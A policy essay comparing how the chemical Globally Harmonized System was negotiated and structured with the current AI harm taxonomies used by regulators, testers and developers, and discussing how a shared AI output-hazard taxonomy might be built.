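# Negotiating and maintaining a shared taxonomy of AI output hazards: what the GHS for chemicals shows

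## Hazard classification and the differences the GHS set out to remove

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a voluntary United Nations text with common rules for deciding whether a chemical is hazardous, how hazardous it is, and which words and symbols its label must carry. The UN first published it in 2003 and revises it every two years. It was meant to replace the separate classification criteria used by the United States, Canada, the European Union and the transport sector, under which the same drum of solvent could need different warnings depending on where it was and who was handling it.

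Regulators, testers and developers of AI systems now use lists of harmful outputs that can conflict in a similar way. To judge whether the chemical method could help them, we first need to understand how it works.

### From test data to a label

The tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) divides classification into three steps. The classifier, usually the company that makes or imports the chemical, gathers the relevant data, reviews them to identify the chemical's hazards, and compares the data with agreed criteria to decide whether the chemical counts as hazardous and to what degree.

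A hazard class is a kind of hazard, such as carcinogenicity or the flammability of liquids. A hazard category is a grade within a class, and Category 1 is the highest. Depending on the class, the grade may reflect the severity of the hazard or the strength of the evidence for it. For example, a known human carcinogen and a suspected one fall into different categories, even if the suspected one later turns out to be more potent. A cut-off value is the number at which a chemical enters a category or moves from one to the next.

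The procedure is simplest for flammable liquids, whose category depends on two measurements, the initial boiling point and the flash point. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which an ignition source sets the liquid's vapour alight under test conditions.

| Category | Flash point | Initial boiling point | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 23 °C | 35 °C or lower | Danger | Extremely flammable liquid and vapour |
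| 2 | below 23 °C | above 35 °C | Danger | Highly flammable liquid and vapour |
| 3 | 23 to 60 °C | not needed | Warning | Flammable liquid and vapour |
| 4 | above 60 and up to 93 °C | not needed | Warning | Combustible liquid |

Acetone, the solvent in many nail polish removers, has a flash point of about −20 °C and boils at 56 °C. It therefore belongs in Category 2, and its label carries a flame symbol, the word "Danger" and the second statement in the table. A liquid with a flash point above 93 °C falls outside the class.

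Classifying health hazards is less precise than classifying flammable liquids by flash point. Acute toxicity, meaning poisoning by a single dose or a short exposure, is still measured by a number, the LD50, which is the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half the test animals. A lower LD50 means a more toxic substance, and an LD50 of 5 or less by mouth puts a substance in Category 1. For carcinogenicity, the classifier has to weigh epidemiology, animal studies and laboratory work together, using expert judgement where they conflict. Good human data generally take precedence, but a lack of human cases does not cancel a positive result from a well-run animal study. The GHS does not require new tests for health hazards and accepts existing data from any sound and validated method. It specifies particular tests only for physical hazards, where methods are more clear-cut.

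Then there are mixtures, many of which nobody has tested as a whole. Where test data for the complete mixture exist, the classifier generally uses them. Failing that, the classifier may reason from similar mixtures with known results, and failing that, calculates from the ingredients. For acute toxicity the formula is:

100 / ATE(mixture) = sum over all ingredients of C / ATE

Here C is the percentage of an ingredient in the mixture and ATE is its acute toxicity estimate, which is the LD50 where one exists. Suppose a product contains 10% of an ingredient with an oral LD50 of 100 mg/kg, and the rest is water, which the formula ignores. Then 100 / ATE(mixture) = 10 / 100, so the estimate for the product is 1,000 mg/kg. This puts the product in Category 4, while the undiluted ingredient is in Category 3.

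The category determines most of the label. Each category has a fixed signal word, a fixed hazard statement and, in most cases, a pictogram, typically a black symbol on a white diamond with a red border. The labeller adds precautionary statements (advice such as wearing gloves), the product's name and the supplier's contact details. Information that does not fit on the label goes into the safety data sheet, which has 16 standard headings, from identification and first aid to disposal and transport. The data sheet is mainly for workplaces, and consumers usually have only the label.

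Categories compare severity only within a hazard class. A Category 1 flammable liquid and a Category 1 carcinogen are graded on different scales, although both labels carry the word "Danger".

### Hazard and risk

Everything so far concerns hazard, the capacity of a thing to cause harm, before anyone asks how likely the harm is. Risk is the likelihood of harm once exposure comes into account. The United Nations text puts the relation in a formula:

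hazard × exposure = risk

The formula is a reminder that reducing either factor reduces the risk. For example, a sealed drum of acid is as hazardous as an open one but much less risky to the person beside it. The formula has no units, and nobody uses it for calculations.

Classification deals only with the first term, hazard. National authorities decide exposure limits, packaging rules and bans later. The US State Department's *International Harmonization of Chemical Safety and Health Information*, a 1997 public notice on the planned global system, cautioned against basing such decisions on a hazard classification without also considering risk. In its example, a nurse who mixes cancer drugs may breathe in or touch a hazardous substance, so workplace rules on data sheets and training apply. The patient who takes the same drug gets no hazard label, because a drug regulator has already judged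 the risk of that dose acceptable.

Exposure does affect decisions about which hazards to communicate, although the classification criteria stay the same. Transport rules have left out chronic effects such as cancer because a driver's exposure is brief. For consumer products, the GHS lets authorities base the label on the likelihood of injury, so the label may omit a warning about cancer or harm to reproduction.

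### One chemical, several classifications

By one estimate, as many as 650,000 hazardous chemical products were in distribution in the United States alone when the State Department published its notice. Four major systems governed how companies classified and labelled such products: those of the United States, Canada and the European Union, and the UN's transport rules. All four aimed to prevent the same sorts of injury, but their criteria differed. A chemical could be classified as flammable for transport in the United States but not for workplace use, or as a carcinogen in the United States but not in the EU.

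Existing schemes could classify the same substance differently even when they agreed on the measurements. According to the State Department, one scheme set the cutoff for "highly toxic" by mouth at an LD50 of 25 mg/kg, and two others set it at 50. A substance with an LD50 of 40 was therefore highly toxic under two schemes but in a less severe category under the third. The symbols and terms used in warnings also varied from system to system.

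A company that sold one product in the United States, Canada and the EU generally needed at least three sets of labels and data sheets, and possibly more if it also sold in Japan. Large exporters could employ specialists to keep track of the rules, but small companies often could not, and according to the notice, the burden might shut them out of international trade. Because the criteria differed, companies might also have to test the same chemical several times, using more laboratory animals. The people handling the chemical faced conflicting or incomplete information about what was in the container.

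Rules also conflicted within countries. American agencies responsible for workers, consumers, transport and the environment had different requirements for the same chemicals, partly because they worked under different statutes. The State Department expected that harmonizing these domestic rules could affect many more producers and users than the international side of the project. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a training guide from the UN research institute UNITAR, describes the same problem for products that passed from one set of rules to another within a single country. Many countries had no classification system at all.

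These accounts establish what kind of conflict existed and why, but not how many products it affected. The State Department gave the flammability and cancer cases without naming a chemical, and it had an interest in harmonization, which the US government had pursued since 1984. The UN text and the UNITAR guide give much the same examples, also without naming chemicals.

The GHS has not removed every difference between transport and workplace classification. A note to its criteria for flammable liquids allows transport regulators to treat a liquid with a flash point above 35 °C and up to 60 °C as non-flammable if it does not keep burning in a specified test. The same liquid can remain a Category 3 flammable liquid in the workplace. The difference is now a written exception that a company can look up.

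### The GHS today

The GHS is a non-binding international agreement, not a formal treaty, according to HSE's *Background*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. It takes effect when a competent authority, the national or regional body responsible for a field such as workplace safety, writes it into law. Under the building block approach, that authority may choose which classes and categories to adopt but should not alter their criteria. The tenth edition groups the classes into 17 chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards. The eleventh edition extends the system to chemicals that contribute to global warming. It appeared online on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025), from the trade news service ChemRadar. Over 70 countries have adopted the GHS or are working on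 it, according to *Draft RCNYO statement for introduction of the report of the Secretary-General* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which provides the secretariat. The UNITAR guide cites a 2019 UN outlook, which reported that the system was not operational in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries and economies in transition.

### Harmful outputs from AI systems

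AI systems produce text, images, audio, code and advice. An output hazard is a kind of harm that these outputs can cause or help cause. Outputs that present such hazards include working instructions for a nerve agent, a sexual image of a child, code that locks a hospital's files for ransom, and a wrong dose of a medicine stated with confidence. An AI harm taxonomy is a list of defined kinds of harm from AI that people use to test, restrict or report on AI systems.

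Some taxonomies cover much more than outputs. CSET's *Summary of Adding Structure to AI Harm* describes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The framework defines AI harm as harm, or the potential for harm, with a direct link to the behaviour of an AI system. It separates tangible harm, which someone can observe and verify, from intangible harm, and it separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The second distinction is useful for recording incidents, but it differs from the distinction between hazard and risk used for chemicals. Acetone is classified as hazardous because it is flammable, regardless of whether it has caused a fire or is likely to.

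The CSET framework also does not impose a single interpretation of harm. Its users can add categories and supply their own definitions, which is useful to researchers with different questions. The GHS rule is nearly the opposite, since an authority may leave out a category but should not rewrite it. Two groups using the CSET framework could disagree about which cases count as harm, much as the chemical systems of the 1990s shared an aim but differed in their criteria.

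Regulators need these definitions to specify which outputs the law restricts and which incidents companies must report. Evaluators, the people who test AI systems, write prompts for each category and measure the violation rate, which is how often the system gives an output that the taxonomy forbids. Developers turn their taxonomies into rules for users, training material and filters. The three groups could rely on one another's work more easily if their categories matched. Suppose one evaluator reports a violation rate of 2% for self-harm and another reports 4% for the same system. The second may have found a weakness that the first missed, or may have counted advice on extreme dieting, which the first left out.

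National law is another source of disagreement. Publicly spreading a chatbot's essay denying the Holocaust may be a crime in Germany, but the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States. A guide to growing cannabis at home describes an activity that is legal in most of Canada but a crime in Japan.

Such cases only partly resemble the old conflicts over chemicals. Regulators agreed that cancer was a harm but disagreed about what evidence was enough to classify a chemical as a carcinogen. Some disputes about AI outputs are similar, such as how much detail a description of a poison must contain before it amounts to instructions. A common criterion could in principle settle that question. The Holocaust essay is harder because the two legal systems disagree on whether the state may punish the expression at all, and no measurement of the text would resolve that disagreement.

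The GHS includes a negotiating procedure, categories, cut-off values, labels, a revision cycle and a way for countries to adopt the system piece by piece. A taxonomy of AI outputs for several jurisdictions might borrow some of these parts and not need others.

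## How the GHS was negotiated

The GHS was adopted in December 2002, thirteen years after the first formal request for common chemical hazard rules in June 1989. Before the negotiators could compare criteria, they had to agree on whose rules to start from, who would do the technical work and what to do when the experts disagreed. Negotiators of an AI taxonomy would have to make the same choices.

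### From the 1989 resolution to the 2003 text

Harmonisation was already well advanced in transport. The UN Economic and Social Council set up a committee of experts on the transport of dangerous goods in 1953, and the committee published its first recommendations three years later. According to the OECD's *Harmonised Integrated Classification System for Human Health and Environmental Hazards* (2001), transport was the only sector that had largely harmonised its hazard classification and labelling. The OECD is an organisation of mostly industrialised countries that also publishes standard methods for testing chemicals.

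In June 1989 the conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all take part, was discussing a convention on chemicals at work. It adopted a resolution from India's government on harmonising classification and labelling. The ILO's *Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001) recounts that the resolution called for an assessment of how large the task would be and a report on the results.

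A meeting of experts in Geneva reviewed the report in November 1991, and the ILO's director-general received the updated version in December 1992. The report identified the existing systems that any common scheme would have to reconcile. The equivalent for AI would be a survey of the taxonomies in use, their legal force and their differences, completed before anyone drafts a new list.

The Geneva experts also recommended forming a group to coordinate the work. Lube Media's *Global Harmonisation of Hazard Communication*, a trade article from November 2000, dates the group's approval to 29 January 1992. The OECD's account places the group's creation after the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro that June. The trade article is probably right, since it also dates one of the group's meetings to that March. If so, the Rio conference gave a deadline and political backing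 to work that specialists had already begun.

The Rio action plan, Agenda 21, called for a harmonised classification system and a "compatible" labelling system by 2000, if feasible. This wording was chosen because governments thought common classification criteria might be achievable but doubted that identical labels would suit every sector.

In 1994 a new intergovernmental forum on chemical safety set deadlines of 1997 for the classification criteria and 2000 for labels and data sheets, but the negotiators missed both. The OECD's member countries endorsed most of the health and environmental criteria for single substances in November 1998, and the remaining criteria, including those for mixtures, in November 2000 and June 2001. The coordinating group finished its draft in 2001 and handed it to a new UN sub-committee. The GHS was adopted in December 2002 and published in 2003.

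The handover led to a disagreement, recorded in the United Nations' *Report of the Sub-Committee of Experts on its Second Session* (2002), over whether the new body could reopen what the old one had settled. Australia's expert said that the sub-committee did not have to accept the draft unchanged. The European Commission's representative replied that any changes should be limited to clarification and format. The chair concluded, much as the Commission had proposed, that the secretariat would make formatting and minor editorial changes and otherwise proceed with the draft as it stood. Negotiators of an AI taxonomy could agree in advance on how much of the text its future maintainers may reopen.

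### Four major systems and three technical bodies

The negotiators could not give every national system equal weight. According to Lube Media, a substance with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg was "toxic" in the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea, "harmful" in the EU, Australia, Malaysia and Thailand, "non-toxic" in India and "not dangerous" in China. Under the transport rules, it was slightly toxic as a liquid and unclassified as a solid.

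The ILO report identified four major systems: those of the United States, Canada and the EU, and the UN transport rules. According to the State Department, the ILO chose them because they had a broad effect around the world and were important to the people who used chemicals. They became the main basis for the negotiations, but the experts also considered other systems. Japan's requirements supplied a compromise cut-off for acute toxicity, according to United Nations training slides on the history of the GHS.

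Choosing these four made agreement easier, partly because it left out systems built on different foundations. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Classification and Labeling Systems for Chemicals* (2011, with text from the 1990s) describes one such system, used by the former Soviet Union and its economic partners. That system's scientific basis and test methods differed significantly from the others, and its criteria for classifying hazards included exposure standards. China used a similar system, so it had to adjust more to rules based mainly on other countries' practice. An AI negotiation could also start from the few taxonomies with the widest legal or commercial reach and turn to the rest for compromises, but countries whose taxonomies were not in the first group might have less reason to adopt the result.

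The coordinating group divided the technical work among three bodies. The OECD took health and environmental hazards because of its experience with test methods. The UN transport experts, working with the ILO, took physical hazards such as flammability and agreed by consensus to start from the existing transport definitions. The ILO took hazard communication, meaning labels and data sheets. That work depended on the other two tasks, because the hazard categories had to be defined before anyone could assign warnings to them.

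The coordinating group met twice a year to assign work and check progress. It included governments, international organisations and representatives of industry, labour and environmental groups. The United States chaired the group, and the ILO ran its secretariat. Part of the group's job was to combine work by people who did not always use the same terms. The ILO's drafters found that participants had been using "hazard class", "hazard level" and "hazard category" for the same thing.

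Developing countries had more access to some of these bodies than to others. The OECD had 29 member countries and described all of them as industrialised. The working group on physical hazards had 32, including China, India, Morocco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

For AI outputs, specialists in chemical and biological weapons could write the criteria for weapons instructions, child-protection bodies could write the criteria for sexual images of children, and a third group could design the documentation. A coordinating group would have to make sure that "severe" meant the same thing in every chapter.

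### The ten principles

The coordinating group put ten principles into its terms of reference. In shortened form, they were:

1. Harmonisation should not lower the protection of workers, consumers, the public or the environment.
2. Classification concerns only hazards that arise from a chemical's intrinsic properties.
3. Harmonisation means a common basis from which authorities for transport, consumers, workplaces and the environment can select what they need.
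4. The work covers both classification criteria and communication tools such as labels and data sheets.
5. All existing systems will have to change, with transitional measures to help.
6. International organisations of employers, workers, consumers and other interested groups should take part.
7. The work should address whether the intended readers understand the hazard information.
8. Authorities should accept existing test data when companies reclassify chemicals.
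9. The new system may require changes to test methods.
10. Hazard communication should protect health and safety without exposing confidential business information.

The first principle meant that no government had to explain to its workers or consumers why an international agreement had weakened their protection. American agencies had adopted a stricter version in 1992, under which the harmonised system should normally follow the most risk-averse existing approach. In the dispute over where "highly toxic" should end, they therefore favoured an LD50 of 50 mg/kg over 25, because it covered more chemicals. Such a rule tends to widen a common system's coverage. Lube Media expected the GHS to require labels on more substances than EU law then did, although a few might lose theirs.

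A similar agreement on AI would assure each government that it could keep restricting any output it restricts now. But if negotiators always adopted the broadest existing definition of a harmful output, the shared taxonomy would cover a good deal of lawful speech and useful advice. They would probably also need to guarantee that no category would restrict more than its purpose requires.

Under the fifth principle, no party could offer its own law as the finished standard and wait for the others to adopt it. The version the State Department published in 1997 referred specifically to the four major systems, all of which would have to change. The changes did not have to be equal, and the transport experts had an advantage on physical hazards because the work began from their definitions. For AI, the same commitment would require each participating regulator and developer to accept at the outset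 that some of its definitions would change.

Without the eighth principle, companies might have had to repeat many tests, which is why the US agencies had asked for a way to "grandfather" data from older schemes. The 1997 text covered "validated" data, but the version that the OECD printed in 2001 omitted that word. The principle works well for chemicals because a measurement can still be used after a committee moves a cut-off, so a substance can change category without another animal test.

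AI evaluators could do something similar by keeping the prompts and outputs from their tests and regrading the outputs under new definitions. A published violation rate would not be enough, because it does not show which outputs counted as violations. Even a complete set of outputs describes only one version of a system, which the developer may replace within months.

### The OECD's four steps

The OECD's advisory group took each health or environmental hazard through the same four steps.

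The work began with reviews of the existing classification systems, covering their criteria, the science behind them, the reasons for them and how people used them. The OECD published several of these reviews separately, including those on eye irritation, reproductive toxicity and mixtures. Readers could therefore see where the systems differed before anyone proposed a compromise.

The second step was a written proposal for a harmonised system, with criteria for each category, which members discussed and amended. The group could keep the common element where existing systems had similar criteria. If the criteria differed, it looked for a compromise and examined the scientific basis, seeking agreement on test methods and how to interpret data before agreement on the criteria themselves. For some hazards, no existing system had criteria, so the group wrote its own.

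At the third step, the group tried to reach consensus on the revised proposal. If it could not, it recorded the specific points of disagreement as alternatives in another revision, so a dispute over one criterion did not have to hold up the rest of the proposal.

In the fourth step, the final proposal went to the OECD's Joint Meeting, a body of member-country delegates, for approval, and then to the coordinating group. The OECD's description of the procedure includes no vote or other rule for choosing between recorded alternatives, so the procedure could identify exactly where a disagreement lay, but resolving it still required someone to concede.

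The ILO's group on labels worked in much the same way. It began with many options for each part of the label, narrowed them down and then wrote a final proposal. Members had widely differing opinions on consumer labels based on the likelihood of injury, which some countries already used. The draft that reached the UN in 2001 dealt with these labels in an annex.

Suppose negotiators on an AI taxonomy agreed that instructions for suicide belonged under self-harm but could not agree whether advice on extreme dieting did too. Under the OECD procedure, they would keep the agreed definition and refer the dieting question to a higher body as two alternative sentences, each with its reasons. Evaluators could start work on the agreed part in the meantime.

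### Disputes still open in May 2000

The coordinating group met in Geneva on 25 and 26 May 2000, the year the project was due to end. According to the United Nations' *Draft report on the sixteenth consultation* (2000), the experts had agreed on criteria for allergic sensitisation in mixtures and were close to agreeing on those for acute toxicity, but they still had to settle the criteria for irritation, cancer and several other hazards. Five drafting groups were working on the text.

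Gregor Oberreuter of the German transport ministry reported that, among the physical hazards, only the classification of aerosols was unresolved. Experts had agreed on how to test spray cans, but the EU and US industry could not agree on the criteria and levels.

CSPA's *Critères d'inflammabilité des aérosols* (2001), a paper from the American trade association for aerosol makers, sets out one side of the argument. A central measurement was deflagration density, the amount of spray per cubic metre of air needed for ignition in an enclosed space. A lower figure means a more flammable spray. The European association, FEA, wanted to call a product "extremely flammable" below 150 grams per cubic metre, and CSPA wanted the line at 70. CSPA estimated the effect on the cans sold in two countries:

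| Proposed cut-off | British cans called extremely flammable | American cans called extremely flammable |
|---|---|---|
| FEA: 150 g/m³ | 77% | 69% |
| CSPA: 70 g/m³ | 72% | 31% |

The choice made little difference in Britain but would more than double the share of American cans with the most severe warning. One reason was that American air-pollution rules had led manufacturers to add water to hairspray, while European hairsprays usually contained none and burned more readily. CSPA calculated these shares from sales figures and typical recipes, not from tests of the cans, and its members stood to gain from the lower cut-off. Its figures still show why agreement on a test did not bring agreement on a cut-off, as each association could work out which products would carry the most severe warning under either one.

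CSPA also argued on safety grounds that someone who sees "extremely flammable" on a fairly harmless product may learn to ignore the warning, and then ignore it on a product that needs it. If that is right, the most cautious cut-off does not always give the most protection, and the first of the ten principles is not enough on its own to decide where the cut-off should be.

Both sides had reason to compromise, and the Americans did so on another test, which measures how far from a flame a spray will ignite. According to CSPA, existing US law set a limit equivalent to 50 or 60 cm. In April 2000 the association, then called CSMA, proposed 30 cm in *Global Harmonization of Systems of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals* (2000). A year later it had accepted 15 cm, although many American products sold as non-flammable would need a new classification.

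The deadlock lasted for more than a year after the May meeting. The United Nations' *Classification criteria for chemicals presenting physical hazards* (2001), a note from April 2001, contains complete criteria for flammable liquids, solids and gases, but for aerosols it has only a definition and a statement that the flammability criteria had yet to be developed. The working group scheduled another discussion for 6 July. By December the draft GHS included an annex on aerosol testing.

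AI developers could reach the same impasse. They might agree on a common set of test prompts but disagree about the violation rate that puts a system in the most severe category, because each would know which category its own products would fall into.

Oberreuter raised a second problem at the May meeting. The secretariat of the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on international shipments of hazardous waste, was drafting criteria for chemical wastes that differed significantly from those of the GHS. He offered to contact the secretariat about it. The treaty already had hazard categories that the transport rules lacked, including one for waste that gives off toxic gas in contact with air or water. That November, Lube Media called the matter controversial and reported that the GHS would not cover waste and that other groups would deal with it, possibly using a different system.

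Even under a common system, a chemical could receive a second classification once it was discarded. An AI taxonomy would run a similar risk if, for example, a treaty body on cybercrime or child protection defined the same outputs separately. The coordinating group would need to identify such bodies early and invite them to take part.

### Industry and labour

Companies and unions helped draft the GHS. At the OECD, official advisory bodies for business and trade unions joined all the discussions. The ILO's labelling group had representatives from twelve countries, plus four from industry and four from workers, according to *Global harmonized system of hazard communication for chemicals* (2000), an article from Concawe, the European oil companies' environmental organisation. The smaller team that oversaw the ILO draft included six government experts, two representatives of employers and one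 of workers.

The balance of representation was different in other groups. The UN's list of participants in the working group on physical hazards includes seven industry associations and no trade union or consumer organisation, although the ILO took part. Two workers' representatives spoke at the May 2000 meeting of the coordinating group. The attendance list for that meeting includes at least a dozen people from companies (including Shell, Procter & Gamble and Henkel) and trade associations.

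The negotiators needed industry's test results and its knowledge of what its products contained. Industry could also use that knowledge to argue for a cut-off that suited it, as the aerosol dispute shows. Workers' representatives brought the experience of their members, who had to read the labels and handle the drums. They were also involved in putting the system into use. In May 2000, one of them proposed using an existing safety programme run by industry and labour to publicise the GHS and train people in it.

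In an AI negotiation, developers would hold most of the data on what their systems produce. Groups that work with the people harmed, such as suicide-prevention charities and fraud investigators, would need seats in both the technical groups that develop the definitions and the body that approves them.

### A voluntary text and the limits of each authority's power

In February 1997 the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety recommended that the harmonised system be non-binding. Lube Media reported that the negotiators had considered a binding mechanism but thought it impracticable at the time. The choice allowed countries to join the technical work without promising to enact the result, but it also weakened the deadlines. When the May 2000 meeting discussed a target of 2008 for worldwide adoption, the chair of the transport committee called it very ambitious. Others admitted that the date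 was arbitrary but thought it might speed things up.

In December 2001, Germany's expert observed that the draft seemed to let each country implement the GHS in its own way, so exporters would still have to meet every importing country's requirements. He asked whether this was intended, and the US expert and the European Commission's representative confirmed that it was. Exporters would have common criteria but would still need to check national law. A voluntary AI taxonomy would be a published text that regulators could write into their own laws and evaluators could use in their tests, but neither would have to.

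Even a voluntary agreement is of little use if negotiators cannot make the agreed changes at home. Under the US agencies' 1992 principles, participants would need an accurate description of the existing systems before talks on any element began. They would also need to understand how far each authority could modify its position, including whether a requirement came from policy, regulation or statute. An agency can often revise its own policy, but changing a regulation usually requires a formal procedure, and changing a statute requires legislation. The State Department warned that some US agencies might need new legislation before they could adopt the GHS.

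The ten international principles contain no such requirement. One would be worth adding for AI outputs, because the sources of the rules vary even more. A developer can rewrite its usage policy in a day, but a German official cannot agree to give up the criminal law on Holocaust denial, and an American official cannot offer an exception to the First Amendment. If each delegation marked its definitions in this way before the talks began, the negotiators could spend their time on the ones that someone present had the power to change.

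## The AI harm taxonomies now in use and where they conflict

A survey of AI taxonomies has more to cover than the ILO's survey of chemical systems, which identified four major ones. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 AI risk frameworks and notes that most such taxonomies have appeared only in research papers. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) concludes that no agreed list of harms exists. A negotiation would more likely start from the few lists that regulators, testers and developers already use.

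### The main taxonomies

AILuminate is a family of chatbot tests from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides the taxonomy's 12 hazard categories into three groups. The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. The nonphysical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which a tester can leave out if they are irrelevant to the product.

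Ghosh and colleagues grade the response, not the prompt, and define each category by what a response may and may not contain. A response may describe suicide, for example, but may not encourage it. The self-harm category includes disordered eating, so it covers some advice on extreme dieting. They also distinguish hazard from risk, and state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. In that respect, their taxonomy is the closest of the AI lists to the GHS. No law requires anyone to use their taxonomy. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes version 1.1, which covers English and French.

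The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists 12 risks in its generative AI profile, published as AI 600-1 in July 2024, but the matching number is a coincidence. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), is a companion to NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, includes among the most significant risks access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and confabulation, the confident statement of falsehoods that most people call hallucination. The profile also covers privacy, bias, information integrity and environmental impacts. A tester can find confabulation by reading a chatbot's reply, but can't tell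 from the reply how much electricity the data centre used to produce it.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has the shortest list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the Code's four systemic risks as CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers assess whether a model could contribute to these kinds of harm, and they consider characteristics including the size, speed and reversibility of the impact. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the Code to show that it meets binding duties under the EU AI Act.

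China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to spreading false and harmful information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
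- seven violations of other people's rights;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information.

Under the standard, providers should filter their training data for the 29 risks in the first four groups and test generated content against all 31, with a minimum pass rate. The standard is recommended, not mandatory (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). However, providers have a practical reason to follow it, because its stated purposes include supporting the registration and testing of AI services that can influence public opinion.

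China also released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a move from a static list of risks to guidance for a system's whole life cycle. The first version came from the same technical committee as the national standard. Chin's outline of it has seven headings: three for risks inherent in the technology (models and algorithms, data, and AI systems) and four for risks from its use (cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical). These headings can help officials organise policy, but they are too broad for a tester to use in grading a chatbot's reply.

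Researchers have also built taxonomies to classify published risks and reported incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks described in other frameworks. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, it now holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, up from 777 risks from 43 in an earlier version. It sorts them by cause, including whether a person or an AI system is responsible and whether the harm is intentional, and separately by consequence. AIAAIC, another public database, records more than 2,200 incidents and controversies that the media have covered. An extension of its taxonomy has nine categories of harm and 69 subcategories.

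Finally, a developer's usage policy is part of its terms with users and restricts what they may do with its systems. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) examined 16 such policies and found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Stability AI were the most comprehensive. Developers revise these policies often. When OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2024, for example, it removed entries on depicting violence and on military uses.

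| Taxonomy | Author | Legal force | What it classifies | Categories | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons | None | Chatbot responses | 12 | 1.1 |
| AI 600-1 | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Risks across a system's life cycle | 12 | July 2024 |
| General-purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the AI Act | Models | 4 | July 2025 |
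| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese standards authorities | Recommended, and supports registration | Training data and generated content | 31 | In force November 2025 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Chinese cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | AI technology and its uses | 7 headings in the first version | 2.0, September 2025 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT FutureTech | None | Risks described in other frameworks | 1,725 entries | 2026 count |
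| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | AIAAIC and outside researchers | None | Incidents | 9, with 69 subcategories | 2026 description |
| OpenAI usage policy | OpenAI | Contract with users | Uses | Over 70% of AIR 2024's 45 mid-level categories | January 2024 text |

### How AIR 2024 combined government and company rules

AIR 2024 was designed to combine government and company rules into a single tree. Its sources were eight government policies (two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China) and the 16 company documents, which came from nine developers. The researchers read each document line by line and manually extracted every risk it named, because a language model might have invented entries. They then merged entries that differed only in wording and grouped the results into broader categories.

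The entries on professional advice show how the merging worked. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, including law, medicine, accounting and finance. The researchers treated legal, medical and financial advice as risks shared by the two policies, and gave accounting a separate entry because only Google had named it. All of these entries are listed under "advice in heavily regulated industries".

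The finished tree has 314 detailed risks, grouped into 45 categories, 16 larger groups and four main branches. The total of 314 makes the rules look more varied than they are. Sixty entries come from pairing each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, and another 72 come from pairing privacy violations with types of sensitive data. Together these make up 42% of the tree.

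The overlap between governments was modest. The researchers found 23 of the 45 categories in EU rules and 23 in Chinese rules, but they give both 16 and 20 as the figure for the United States. They report seven categories common to all three jurisdictions but then name ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations, discrimination and misrepresentation. Either number probably overstates the agreement. One of the shared categories is "other unlawful/criminal activities", whose contents depend on each country's criminal law. Most of the EU's 23 also come from recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims, and only seven had mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

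The researchers divided harassment into 11 detailed risks, such as threats, shaming and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Every company policy they reviewed mentioned harassment, but no company named more than six of these risks. Two developers could therefore both report prohibiting harassment but remove different outputs.

Much of the government side of the tree is now out of date. The American entries came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That order was the only source, government or company, for the category of harm to workers through surveillance or worse jobs. The tree predates the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice, and Golpayegani and colleagues report that amendments to the AI Act took effect in July 2026. In China, the national standard has replaced the 2024 technical document that the researchers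 used, though it still lists 31 risks.

### One false claim under each taxonomy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short biography of a serving member of parliament. The reply states that she was convicted of taking bribes. She has never been charged with bribery, and the user does not want to harm her.

| Taxonomy | Where the claim falls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Defamation | It is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
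| AI 600-1 | Confabulation | The system presented an invention as fact |
| EU Code of Practice | Nowhere | One false biography is not a systemic risk |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Defamation of reputation, and false and harmful information | The claim fits an entry in each of two groups |
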